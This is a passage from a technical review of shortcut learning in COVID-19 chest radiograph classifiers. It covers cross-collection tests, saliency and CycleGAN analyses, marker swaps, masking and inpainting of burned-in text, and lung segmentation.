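A developer might mistake the AUCs of 0.68 and 0.62 for modest success on a new collection, even though the network's input images contained hardly any lung. The positives in this test still came from GitHub-COVID and only the negatives were new, so the network may have relied on features of that collection.

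### Testing on a second pair of collections

Maguolo and Nanni suggested looking for negatives that resemble the COVID-19 images more closely. DeGrave and colleagues tried a version of this, using whole radiographs and an outside test in which both the positives and the negatives were new. They built two datasets. Dataset I followed the common recipe of GitHub-COVID plus ChestX-ray14. Dataset II combined PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19+, which come from the same region of Spain and from a shared research team. DeGrave and colleagues describe the four collections as follows:

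| | ChestX-ray14 (I) | GitHub-COVID (I) | PadChest (II) | BIMCV-COVID-19+ (II) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 112,120 | 408 | 96,270 | 1,596 |
| With COVID-19 | 0 | 312 | 0 | 1,596 |
| AP view | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |

They trained a DenseNet-121 on each dataset, repeated this with five random splits, and tested every network on both datasets. Networks trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.992 on internal test data and 0.76 on Dataset II. Those trained on Dataset II averaged 0.995 internally and 0.70 on Dataset I. These values come from the October 2020 preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.

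DeGrave and colleagues describe the drop for Dataset I as a loss of half the performance, which is true only if performance means the AUC's margin above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. That margin shrank from 0.492 to 0.26 for Dataset I, a loss of 47%, and from 0.495 to 0.20 for Dataset II, a loss of 60%. In a 2021 news article, the University of Washington's Allen School described the drop as accuracy falling by half, but halving the AUC itself would reduce the classifier to guessing.

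The team had expected Dataset II to be safer because its images came from a single region. But PadChest comes from one hospital and stops in 2017, while the COVID-19 images come from several hospitals during the pandemic. All the positive images still came from one collection and all the negative images from the other. Choosing collections that seem similar does not solve the problem if each supplies only one class.

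### Other explanations for the gap

A gap of this size might have causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested three of them.

The team tested whether the network picked up irrelevant detail because its millions of weights made it flexible enough to do so. They trained two simpler models, AlexNet and a logistic regression on 1,024 image features from a network trained only on everyday photographs. Neither did better on images from outside the training data. Janizek, a member of the team, said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the network's design had little effect, but better data had a large one.

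The main networks were trained to detect 14 other findings alongside COVID-19, which might have interfered with COVID-19 detection. Networks trained to detect only COVID-19 did no better, with external AUCs of 0.74 and 0.62.

Finally, the COVID-19 label might mean different things in the two datasets. GitHub-COVID consists largely of published figures, which probably show clear signs of disease. Patients in BIMCV-COVID-19+ had a positive laboratory test, and some may have had normal-looking lungs. The team relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted possible COVID-19. For networks trained on Dataset II, the internal AUC became 0.973 and the external AUC 0.74. The gap narrowed from about 0.30 to 0.23, so differing labels may explain some of the original gap but probably not most of it.

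*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) points out that radiologists do not routinely or accurately diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays alone, so the highest achievable AUC is also unknown. An external score of 0.76 could be near the limit or far below it. This makes the internal scores of 0.99 even harder to attribute to the lungs.

### Saliency maps and generated images

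To find out which features the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the score. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares the radiograph *x* with reference images *x′*, here COVID-negative images from the training set. For pixel *i*, with *f* as the network's output, the influence is

influence of *i* = average of (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, calculated at *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)

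The fraction α runs from 0 (the reference image) to 1 (the radiograph). At a random value of α, the method measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the pixel and multiplies this by the pixel's difference from the reference. It then averages the results over many references and values of α.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted laterality markers, or the arrows and labels that journals had added to figures in GitHub-COVID. The map for one COVID-19 image was brightest in the bottom corners, and the map for another was bright only at the diaphragm, the muscle below the lungs. The team checked the method on 100 images by replacing the most highlighted 10% of pixels. This changed the model's output significantly more than replacing the same number of pixels at random.

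A saliency map shows where a network responds but not what about that area matters. The team therefore also trained a CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn images of one group into convincing images of another. One network, *G*, turns COVID-negative radiographs into COVID-positive ones, and another, *F*, does the reverse. Two further networks learn to tell the generated images from real ones, which forces *G* and *F* to change whatever gives them away. An extra term in the loss keeps the rest of the image intact:

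cycle loss = average |*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*| + average |*G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*|

Here *x* is a negative image and *y* a positive one. Converting an image and then reversing the conversion should return the original, which makes *G* and *F* less likely to alter the patient's ribs.

The lungs in the generated images were cloudier when the system added COVID-19 and clearer when it removed the disease. This matches the real disease, so a network can learn at least some true signs from these data. But the system also added or erased laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

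The original classifiers had an AUC above 0.99 on real images. On converted images, scored against the original labels, their AUC dropped to 0.14 for one dataset and 0.11 for the other, which means they usually scored images according to the class the CycleGAN had converted them to. The CycleGAN had therefore changed most of the features the classifiers used. Because it changed lungs, markers and borders together, this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

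### The marker swap test

To isolate the markers, DeGrave and colleagues edited the radiographs by hand. The test compares the effect of exchanging two markers with the effect of exchanging arbitrary pieces of the same images:

1. Choose one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative radiograph, each with a laterality marker, and record the classifier's output for both.
2. Cut out the patch around each marker, exchange the two patches and record the outputs again.
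3. Exchange 1,000 random patches of the same size between the two images, one at a time, and record how far each exchange moves the output.
4. Count the random exchanges that moved the output further than the markers did, in the same direction. If there are *r* of these among *n* exchanges, then *p* = (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

The random patches are the control, because pasting in any rectangle might disturb a network. A small *p* means few random patches had as much effect as the marker. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the marker exchange as one of the possible exchanges, so *p* is never zero. With 1,000 random patches, the lowest possible value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

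The classifier's output is in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the patient has COVID-19. Raising *e* to that number converts it back into odds. In the pair that DeGrave and colleagues show in their main figure, the outputs were:

| | Log odds before | Log odds after | Change | Odds before | Odds after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive image | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | 22,000 to 1 | 79 to 1 |
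| Negative image | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | 1 to 1,050,000 | about 1 to 1 |

A change of −5.63 divides the odds by about 280, and a change of +13.85 multiplies them by about a million. With the new marker, the network's prediction for the negative image went from near certainty that the patient was healthy to about even odds. The positive image still scored 98.8%, so the network must also have used other evidence in that image, either from the lungs or from other traits of the source.

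For the positive image, *p* was 0.001, meaning none of the 1,000 random patches lowered the output as much as the marker. For the negative image it was 0.005, so four random patches raised the output more than the marker did. Perhaps some of them overlapped the marker or contained another feature of the positive image, but we can't tell from the reported numbers.

This is strong evidence that a marker can control the output, but it comes from a single pair of images. In a second pair, where the saliency maps had not highlighted the markers, exchanging them moved the log odds by only 0.01 and 0.09, which was not significantly different from the effect of random patches (*p* = 0.25 and 0.90). The team does not report an average effect over many pairs, so the test can't show how much of the classifier's accuracy depended on markers.

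Shoulder position was another shortcut besides markers. The shoulders tended to reach the top edge of the image in the COVID-19 collections and sit slightly lower in the others. When the team copied the shoulder region of a negative image into its top corners, the log odds of COVID-19 rose from −11.24 to −4.77, which multiplies the odds by about 650. The same change to another negative image raised them by 5.42. Erasing every marker would leave this cue in place, which is partly why later developers tried cutting the image down to the lungs.

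### Shortcuts that survive an external test

The drop in performance on outside images reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there, and a classifier can pass an external test by using shortcuts that still work. To see which traits might carry over, DeGrave and colleagues trained separate networks to recognise the patient's sex and the radiographic view. These networks had AUCs of about 0.95 or more even on outside images, so a COVID-19 classifier could detect both traits at a new hospital.

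Using a patient trait can raise or lower a classifier's score on an external dataset, depending on how the trait relates to the disease there. For example, the share of women was 7.7 percentage points lower in the COVID-19 collection than in the negative one in both datasets. A classifier that called all men positive would therefore have an AUC of about 0.54 on either dataset. On the external test, this would look like successful generalisation, even though the classifier had learned nothing about lungs.

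In Dataset II, 58.1% of the COVID-19 images were AP views, against 4.7% of the negatives, so calling every AP image positive would give an AUC of about 0.77. In Dataset I, AP images were more common among the negatives, and the same rule would give an AUC of about 0.43. Learning this shortcut from Dataset II would make a network do worse on Dataset I.

Shoulder position also carried over, since the average images of the two COVID-19 collections differed from those of the negative collections in a similar way. DeGrave and colleagues conclude from this and the loss of half the performance that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure it directly. It assumes that shortcuts caused the entire drop, although the patients also differed, and nobody retested the networks after removing the shortcuts that carried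 over.

An external test set is most informative when developers know how it was assembled. If its COVID-19 patients are older, more often male or more often X-rayed in bed than the other patients, a classifier can use those differences as shortcuts. Comparing patients of the same sex and similar age, X-rayed in the same view, would remove these three shortcuts but not any that developers haven't identified.

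### What the systematic reviews found

These weaknesses were common across the field. A systematic review of COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020. After screening, 62 had described their methods well enough for a full assessment, and none of their models was fit for clinical use. The reviewers rated 55 of the 62 papers at high risk of bias in at least one respect. Forty-eight tested their models only internally. Sixteen used the children's pneumonia images as a comparison group, often without mentioning that the patients were between one and five years old.

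In *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) found more than a hundred public COVID-19 X-ray datasets, but only nine had enough documentation for a proper assessment of bias. The others failed for reasons such as missing patient information, or because they were copies or mixtures of other datasets.

They then checked which datasets 201 peer-reviewed papers had used. GitHub-COVID appeared in 68% of them. About 60% used images from before the pandemic, mostly as negatives, and around a third used ready-made mixtures. Of the nine datasets that qualified for assessment, only one appeared in more than two papers, and it had the poorest documentation. The nine were little used partly because none had appeared in the literature before November 2020.

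Good documentation would not have been enough. BIMCV-COVID-19+ is one of the nine well-documented collections, but DeGrave and colleagues found a large gap after pairing it with PadChest. Documentation helps developers notice such a problem, but it doesn't supply the missing COVID-negative images.

Mixed collections can also contain one another, so a test that looks external may include training images. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues describe a team that trained on GitHub-COVID and tested on a collection from Hanover that was already part of it. A score from such a test is weak evidence of how well a classifier would work at new hospitals.

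Hospitals probably rarely used these classifiers clinically. DeGrave told the Allen School that hospitals mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests and were wary of liability. At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

The most direct remedy is to have every hospital in a study supply images both with and without COVID-19, as DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* reports on a classifier trained this way, with positives and negatives from the same hospital system and similar processing. It did only modestly better than guessing on images from new sources.

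The options for correcting existing collections are poor. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues know of no method that corrects for complete confounding. Training a network to ignore the source fails in that case because the source and the diagnosis are the same label, so the network would also learn to ignore the diagnosis.

Researchers still build mixed datasets. *Fine-Tuned Segment Anything Model with Low-Rank Adaptation for Chest X-Ray Images*, a 2026 study of lung outlining, combines 552 COVID-19 and 511 normal images from one Saudi hospital with 549 images of viral pneumonia from public collections. An image's source probably matters less for outlining lungs than for diagnosis. But if someone reused these images to train a classifier, it could identify viral pneumonia by recognising the public collections. It might also separate the hospital's two groups by date, because the normal images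 are from 2017 and 2018 and the COVID-19 images are from 2020 and 2021.

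## Masking and inpainting markers and burned-in text

In the marker swap test by DeGrave and colleagues, pasting in one marker multiplied a classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The obvious remedy is to erase such marks before training. A program finds the marks, masks them and fills the masked area with other pixels. Most of the tools come from privacy work meant to hide the patient's identity, so they don't always suit developers who want to hide the hospital's.

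### Finding the marks

The simplest method is to paint a box over each corner without searching the image for marks. This misses any mark outside the corners. According to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, rules based on preset locations may not catch text from different manufacturers and models. People miss marks too, because the date and time on a chest radiograph can be very hard to see.

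Another simple method relies on brightness, since lead letters and printed text are usually among the brightest parts of a radiograph. *Automated diagnosis of COVID-19 with limited posteroanterior chest X-ray images* (2020) describes a mask built from an upper and a lower brightness threshold. The drawback is that necklaces and pacemakers are also bright.

Character recognition software can search radiographs for burned-in letters. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* reports that one such program, Tesseract, was too unreliable to run unchecked, so the researchers looked through every image themselves and put black boxes on 97 of them. They couldn't rely on the DICOM field meant to flag burned-in text either, because it was routinely wrong.

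In *From Redaction to Restoration*, Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026) trained a text detector on pictures of words, including street signs. One network turns the image into a row of narrow columns, a second reads the columns in both directions, and a final step merges repeated letters into words. To test the detector, they printed invented patient details on 29,876 medical images of several types, including X-rays. It found about 94% of the text, but about 15% of what it masked was not text.

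Selby and colleagues tested their quality control tool on chest radiograph collections that they had not used to develop it. The tool removed all marks from 88.5% of images, some from 2.3% and none from 0.4%, while the other 8.9% had no marks. It therefore fully cleaned about 97% of the images that had marks.

At that rate, a collection of 100,000 radiographs would still contain about 2,700 with visible marks. This may not matter if the detector misses marks at random, but it is probably most likely to miss unusual markers, which are likely to be hospital tokens. If most of the remaining marks came from one hospital, they would identify it even more reliably than before.

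Privacy tools can also leave marks in place by design. *Exploring AI-based System Design for Pixel-level Protected Health Information Detection* (2025) explains that some tools remove all text, while others remove only text that seems to identify a patient. *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) describes a selective tool, which compares each piece of text with sensitive values from the file's data fields and overwrites the text if the similarity score is above 49%. It would usually leave a side marker or the words "AP PORTABLE" in place.

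*Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025) describes a contest for de-identification tools in which the organisers counted removing "SEMI-UPRIGHT" as an error. The label doesn't identify anyone, but it suggests that the patient could not stand, so a developer worried about shortcuts would want it removed. Other entries erased a patient's last name but left the first name, or altered the anatomy. Very few test images had private text in the pixels, so the contest can't show which detector works best.

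Kline and colleagues remove all text and save the words in a separate file, so researchers can still look up the patient's position without showing it to the classifier.

### Filling the masked area

Once the mask is in place, the developer has to choose what to put there. The main options differ in what they leave behind and in how they affect the anatomy:

| Fill | What it leaves behind | Risk to anatomy |
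| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | A uniform box with sharp edges, except on a background that is already black | Hides whatever lies under the mask |
| Mean grey | A uniform box, visible even on a black background | Hides whatever lies under the mask |
| Blur | A soft patch in which the text may still be recoverable | Smears fine detail |
| Interpolation from neighbouring pixels | A smooth patch without the grain of the surrounding image | May erase small structures |
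| Generative model | Realistic texture that may differ subtly from the scanner's | May invent structures |

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that masking with grey works poorly on pixels that are already close to the average, because they hardly change.

Kline and colleagues compared the Telea algorithm, an interpolation method, with Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator. They had added the text themselves, so they could check each fill against the original pixels.

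The Telea algorithm starts at the edge of the mask and works inwards. It gives each missing pixel *p* a weighted average of the known pixels *q* within a radius of three pixels:

brightness of *p* = Σ *w*(*p*, *q*) × brightness of *q* / Σ *w*(*p*, *q*)

*w*(*p*, *q*) is proportional to max(0, (*p* − *q*) · *n*) / |*p* − *q*|²

Here *n* is the direction perpendicular to the mask's edge. Pixels near *p* get the most weight, especially those that lie along *n*. Suppose *p* has two known neighbours along *n*, one a pixel away with a brightness of 100 and the other two pixels away with a brightness of 130. Their weights are 1 and 2/4, so *p* gets (100 + 65)/1.5 = 110. The algorithm then treats *p* as known and fills the next pixel. In the middle of a large box, every value is an average of earlier averages, so the patch looks smooth.

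Stable Diffusion 2 fills the masked area with random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the surrounding image. Kline and colleagues used the public version without training it on medical images. Afterwards they copied every pixel outside the mask back from the original, so that only the masked area could change.

The Telea fill had a structural similarity of 0.96 to the true pixels, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.83 for the generator. But its typical brightness error was slightly larger, at 28 compared with 25. Kline and colleagues caution that smooth fills tend to score higher on structural similarity even when they lose fine detail, so the higher score does not prove that the Telea fill preserves anatomy better.

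Copying back the original pixels is an important safeguard. Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) tested inpainting without it in *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*. They prompted OpenAI's image model gpt-image-1 to remove labels outside the hand from 200 children's hand radiographs while preserving the anatomy. The model could edit the whole image, and they generated three versions of each radiograph.

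The results looked realistic, but the bones often appeared more mature, sometimes with fused growth plates. A separate network that estimates bone age was wrong by 6.3 months on average for the originals and 30.1 months for the edited images. Most of its errors were overestimates, but correcting for this still left an average error of 19.6 months. The AUC of a network that predicts the child's sex fell from 0.956 to 0.704. Newer image models may follow such instructions better, but a developer has no reason to let any of them redraw the lungs to erase a letter in the corner.

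A strict mask protects the anatomy only if it is placed correctly. In 0.47% of the test images, the tool by Selby and colleagues mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for a mark and painted over part of the lungs. At that rate, it would do this to about 470 images in a collection of 100,000.

### How the mask becomes a shortcut

Suppose a training set has 1,000 radiographs with pneumonia and 1,000 without. Text appears on 90% of the positive images and 10% of the negative ones, perhaps because the sickest patients had portable X-rays. A classifier that used only the presence of text would have an AUC of (1 + 0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90.

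If a perfect detector finds all the text and covers it with black boxes, 900 positive and 100 negative images will have boxes, so a classifier that looks only for boxes will also have an AUC of 0.90. The shortcut is as strong as before, and the classifier may learn to recognize a black rectangle even more easily than a word.

Detector errors weaken the shortcut only slightly. If the detector misses 6% of the text and puts a box on 5% of the images without text, 851 positive and 139 negative images have boxes. The boxes alone still give an AUC of 0.86, and the network can also use the text that the detector missed. At a new hospital where every image has a box, or none does, the shortcut would be useless.

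Real collections contain such boxes, including those that Johnson and colleagues left in MIMIC-CXR. One reason Kline and colleagues give for restoring the image after masking is that networks might learn from mask edges and blank areas.

Research on explaining image classifiers suggests that a mask can itself reveal an image's class. Researchers often test an explanation by deleting the pixels that seem most important to a classifier, then retraining it to see how much worse it gets. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes training a network on only the masks, with no pixels from the images. The masks revealed almost as much about the class as the masked images did.

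The shape and position of a mask can reveal the label even if every image is masked. A box over "AP PORTABLE" is much wider than a box over "L", so a network could use the width to identify the covered text.

Masks can also mislead a network that was not trained on masked images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a network that classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after researchers blanked out parts of the image.

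One countermeasure is to make the filled pixels hard to recognise. A constant fill fails because a network can find the mask from its exact pixel value. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that interpolating from neighbouring pixels and adding noise prevented networks from using the mask to predict the label. Those experiments removed pixels from ordinary pictures. On a radiograph, the noise would presumably have to match each scanner's grain, or the patch would still stand out.

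### Identical boxes and random boxes

Developers can also leave the boxes visible and make them useless for predicting the label. The most reliable way is to paint identical boxes on every image. In the example, doing this to all 2,000 images would make the AUC from boxes alone 0.5.

Masking with fixed boxes works only if the boxes cover every place where a mark appears in any image. Radiographers may put a lead marker beside the shoulder, so the boxes might have to cover part of the body. Boxes only in the corners are less likely to hide anatomy, but they leave marks elsewhere visible, along with any other features in the rest of the image that reveal its source.

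Random boxes hide less of each image, but they are easy to get wrong. Suppose the developer masks all the text and then adds one extra box to a random half of the images, regardless of the label. The boxes over text are still correlated with the disease. At least one box now appears on 950 positive and 550 negative images, so the presence of a box alone gives an AUC of 0.70. A network that counts the boxes reaches 0.80, because when an image has two boxes, one of them must cover text.

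To remove the link between boxes and labels completely, each pattern of boxes has to be equally common in both classes. One way would be to add to each image a copy of the mask from a random image of the opposite class, so that every image has one mask from each class. If 90% of images in one class and 10% in the other originally have boxes, the chance of at least one box becomes 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91% in both. The number, shapes and positions of the boxes also match on average. This is only a calculation, and it assumes that the network can't distinguish a copied box from one that covers real text.

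| Treatment of the 2,000 images | Positives with a box | Negatives with a box | AUC from boxes alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black boxes over all text | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Same, with an imperfect detector | 851 | 139 | 0.86 |
| Same as the first row, plus an extra box on a random half | 950 | 550 | 0.70, or 0.80 by counting boxes |
| Identical boxes on every image | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
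| Own mask plus one copied from the other class | about 910 | about 910 | 0.50 |

A related idea has been tested on thyroid ultrasound. Doctors often place small markers around a suspicious nodule, and a detector trained on those images can learn to find the markers. *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images* reports that adding fake markers in random places and removing some real ones made the detector somewhat better on images without markers, but that inpainting the markers worked better.

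### Effects on accuracy

None of these experiments measured whether masking or inpainting marks on chest radiographs makes a classifier better at detecting disease at a new hospital. In the closest test, Selby and colleagues trained networks to tell AP from PA views, using original radiographs, inpainted ones, or ones with black boxes over the text.

The network trained on the original images did significantly worse once the text was removed, so it had been relying on words such as "AP". The networks trained without text performed well with either inpainting or black boxes. Heatmaps overlapped least with the erased marks after inpainting, which slightly favours that method. But the view is visible all over the image, so a network can easily identify it without the text. Early pneumonia is much harder to see, so a network trained to detect it might rely more on the boxes.

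Work on skin cancer is also encouraging. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* used inpainting to replace coloured patches that appeared in some photographs, then retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier relied less on the patches, and its overall performance barely changed, but these results did not come from a test at a new clinic.

Sometimes researchers credit text removal with gains that may have other causes. Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors*, cleaned up a British collection of 18,133 COVID-19 radiographs from 14 hospital trusts. Most had text near the border. The team removed it by outlining the lungs and deleting everything else, so they did not use masks over individual marks. They trained a new network after each stage of cleaning:

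| Training and test images | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| All images | 0.72 |
| Without 1,201 abdominal and side views | 0.75 |
| AP images only | 0.81 |
| PA images only | 0.81 |
| AP images with evened-out contrast, cropped to the lungs | 0.88 |
| PA images with the same processing | 0.82 |

The last step changed the contrast, the surroundings and the size of the lungs in the image at once, so the gain from 0.81 to 0.88 can't be attributed to removing the text. Erasing a useful shortcut should lower the score on images from the same hospitals, so the increase suggests that the processing made the lungs easier to read, or that the text had hurt the classifier's performance more than it helped.

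All six scores come from five-fold cross-validation, so images from every hospital trust could appear in both training and testing. Aslani and colleagues also don't mention keeping each patient's images together, although there were more than two per patient on average. Their results don't show how the network would perform at hospitals outside the collection.

More recently, *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI models that answer multiple-choice medical exam questions with images. The team screened the images for text that gives away the answer. One language model transcribed any visible text without using the question or the options. The team then looked for overlap with the correct answer, and a stronger model judged whether the text revealed or strongly hinted at it.

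Of 4,122 cases with visible text, 172 had text that overlapped with the correct answer, and 65 were high-risk. Only 15 of those could be edited without spoiling the image or the question, and 14 of the edited versions passed automated checks. The team did not finish comparing accuracy before and after the edits, so the effect of removing the text is unknown.

Researchers removed arrows, circles and similar hints from 200 images to measure the effect on accuracy. A model edited only the area around each hint, and the researchers pasted the result back into the original image. Accuracy fell by 3.75 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 3.55 for GPT-5.4-mini, but only 0.05 for GPT-5.4, so some models evidently depended on the hints much more than others.

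This kind of screening would miss most of the marks that bias chest radiograph classifiers. A hospital token doesn't name a disease, so it would pass a check for overlap with the answer.

There is evidence that a method that leaves the marks in place can improve accuracy on outside collections. Luo and colleagues had radiologists draw boxes around the signs of disease in 34,501 radiographs and trained a second network to find those areas. For fractures, its AUC on two outside collections was 0.67 and 0.78, compared with 0.51 and 0.55 for the standard classifier. The second network also had a different design and used larger images, so the boxes may not explain the whole improvement.

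## Cutting the image down to the lungs

Removing everything outside the lungs gets rid of the shoulders, the image borders and any undetected text, all of which stay in the image when a developer only masks a marker. The developer also doesn't need to know in advance which marks a hospital uses. Anything that lies over the lungs, such as a cable, remains, and so do the contrast and texture that the X-ray machine gave to the lungs.

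The simpler method is to crop the radiograph to a rectangle around the lungs, which keeps the heart, the spine and parts of the ribs and shoulders. Lung segmentation follows the outline of the lungs more closely and blackens everything outside it.

### From radiograph to lung image

Most developers outline the lungs with a U-Net, a network that returns a probability for every pixel, here the probability that the pixel belongs to a lung. Its first half shrinks the image in steps to capture the overall layout. Its second half enlarges the result again, while direct connections between the halves restore fine detail. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, used a typical procedure:

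1. **Training masks.** A mask is an image with the value 1 on the lungs and 0 elsewhere. The team started with masks from earlier collections, trained the U-Net and had it outline their own radiographs. They checked every outline, drew new masks by hand where the U-Net had failed, and trained it again. They ended up with 1,645 images with masks.
2. **Predicted outline.** The U-Net takes a radiograph of 400 × 400 pixels and produces a mask for it.
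3. **Clean-up.** One operation deletes small specks, which are usually outside the lungs. Another widens the mask slightly and smooths its edge.
4. **Multiplication.** The program multiplies each pixel of the radiograph by its mask value, so the lungs keep their brightness and the rest becomes black.
5. **Crop.** The program cuts the image down to the area of the mask and resizes it to 300 × 300 pixels.

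Researchers have since made lung masks on a larger scale. *COVID-19 Infection Localization and Severity Grading from Chest X-ray Images* (2021) describes COVID-QU, a mixed collection of 33,920 radiographs with lung masks that people and a model produced together. Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, think the collection may be badly biased for diagnosis but useful for training models to outline lungs, because its images come from so many sources.

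The usual measure of an outline is the Dice coefficient. If *A* is the set of pixels in the predicted mask and *B* the set in the true mask, then

Dice = 2 × |*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

The Dice coefficient is 1 when the predicted lung mask matches the true mask perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap, and it equals the F1 score calculated over pixels. Suppose the lungs cover 10,000 pixels and the prediction covers 9,000 of them and nothing else. The Dice coefficient is 18,000/19,000, or 0.947, although a tenth of the lung is missing. If the pneumonia is entirely in that tenth, cutting the image down to the predicted mask removes it from the classifier's input.

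The U-Net of Teixeira and colleagues averaged 0.982 on 83 test images. In *Data Augmentation Using Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, Motamed, Rogalla and Khalvati (2021) segmented the lungs in COVIDx, a popular mixture of COVID-19 collections, because its text and markers matched the diagnosis. Their U-Net reached only 0.835, even though a radiologist drew 900 masks for them. If the whole error were missing lung, the U-Net would have missed about 28% of the lung area.

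### COVID-19 scores with and without the background

Teixeira and colleagues measured how lung segmentation affects COVID-19 classification and source identification. They gathered 2,678 radiographs from eight sources and divided them into COVID-19, "lung opacity" (pneumonia from other causes) and normal. GitHub-COVID supplied 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images. Of the other 2,175 images, 2,000 came from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pneumonia detection contest, which used a subset of ChestX-ray8.

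No COVID-19 image came from the RSNA set, so an image's source was a strong shortcut. A classifier that labeled every image from outside that set as COVID-19 would be right 503 times and wrong 175 times, for an F1 of 0.85.

The team trained three standard networks to make the diagnosis, using either whole or segmented images. They then trained the same designs to tell whether an image came from GitHub-COVID, the RSNA set or elsewhere. The source scores below are averages for the first two groups:

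| Network | COVID-19 F1, whole image | COVID-19 F1, lungs only | Source F1, whole image | Source F1, lungs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The best COVID-19 score fell from 0.94 to 0.83, but the drop varied widely by network, and InceptionV3's score fell by just 0.03. The test set contained only 95 COVID-19 images, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

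Segmentation also made the source harder to identify, but the best F1 for the RSNA images fell only from 0.98 to 0.91. The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because 386 of the 536 test images came from the RSNA set, and labeling every image "RSNA" would score 0.84.

The result for GitHub-COVID is more informative. VGG16's F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.65, still above the 0.37 it would get by always answering "GitHub-COVID". But nearly three quarters of the GitHub-COVID images show COVID-19, so a network could score fairly well by detecting the disease.

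### Whether the lower score is more realistic

Teixeira and colleagues argue that the networks trained on segmented images are more trustworthy despite their lower scores, because those trained on whole images relied on things outside the lungs. The scores would also fall if segmentation removed signs of disease.

The results for the other two classes give some support to their interpretation. Most lung opacity images and nearly all normal images came from the RSNA set, so the source did little to separate these two classes. Their F1 scores fell by at most 0.03, while the score for COVID-19, which had its own sources, fell by up to 0.13. If segmentation had destroyed diagnostic information in general, the score for lung opacity should have fallen more. However, the outlines may have cut away more of the disease in COVID-19 patients.

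The team bases its own argument on heatmaps from two methods. Grad-CAM marks the areas that contribute to a network's score, and the other method divides the image into patches and tests which ones raise the score. Heatmaps for networks trained on whole images were often bright in the upper corners, where text usually appears, while those for networks trained on segmented images were bright over the lungs.

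The first finding is good evidence of a shortcut, but the second is weak evidence of reliability, because a segmented image is black outside the lungs and leaves a network little to use except the lungs. A network that relied on a scanner's texture inside the lungs would produce the same heatmap as one that relied on signs of pneumonia. Researchers still use such heatmaps as evidence. For example, *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to justify lung segmentation for COVID-19.

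In a test by Chapagai and colleagues, a heatmap concentrated on the chest was a poor guide to whether a prediction was correct. For each finding flagged by a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH images, they measured how concentrated the heatmap was on the chest. The AUC of this measure for telling correct flags from incorrect ones was 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. Combining it with the network's confidence, using a formula fitted on NIH images, didn't meaningfully improve the detection of errors at any site and made it worse in Hanoi.

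Teixeira and colleagues also tried to show that the segmented networks detected COVID-19 across sources. They divided the images into two halves and trained on each in turn, testing on the other:

| | COVID-19 images | Other images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half | 418 from GitHub-COVID | 1,000 from RSNA, 156 from GitHub-COVID |
| Second half | 85 from two smaller collections | 1,000 from RSNA, 19 from elsewhere |

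The best network had an average F1 of 0.74, and the AUC reached 0.90. The team concluded that it was identifying COVID-19 rather than the source of the image, but acknowledged that most negative images in both halves came from the RSNA set. Labelling every non-RSNA image as COVID-19 would give an F1 of 0.84 on the first half and 0.90 on the second, both higher than the network's scores. The segmented networks could still partly recognise RSNA images, so this shortcut could explain much of the result.

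They ran this test only on segmented images. Without scores for whole images on the same halves, it can't show whether segmentation helped.

### Keeping or hiding the lungs

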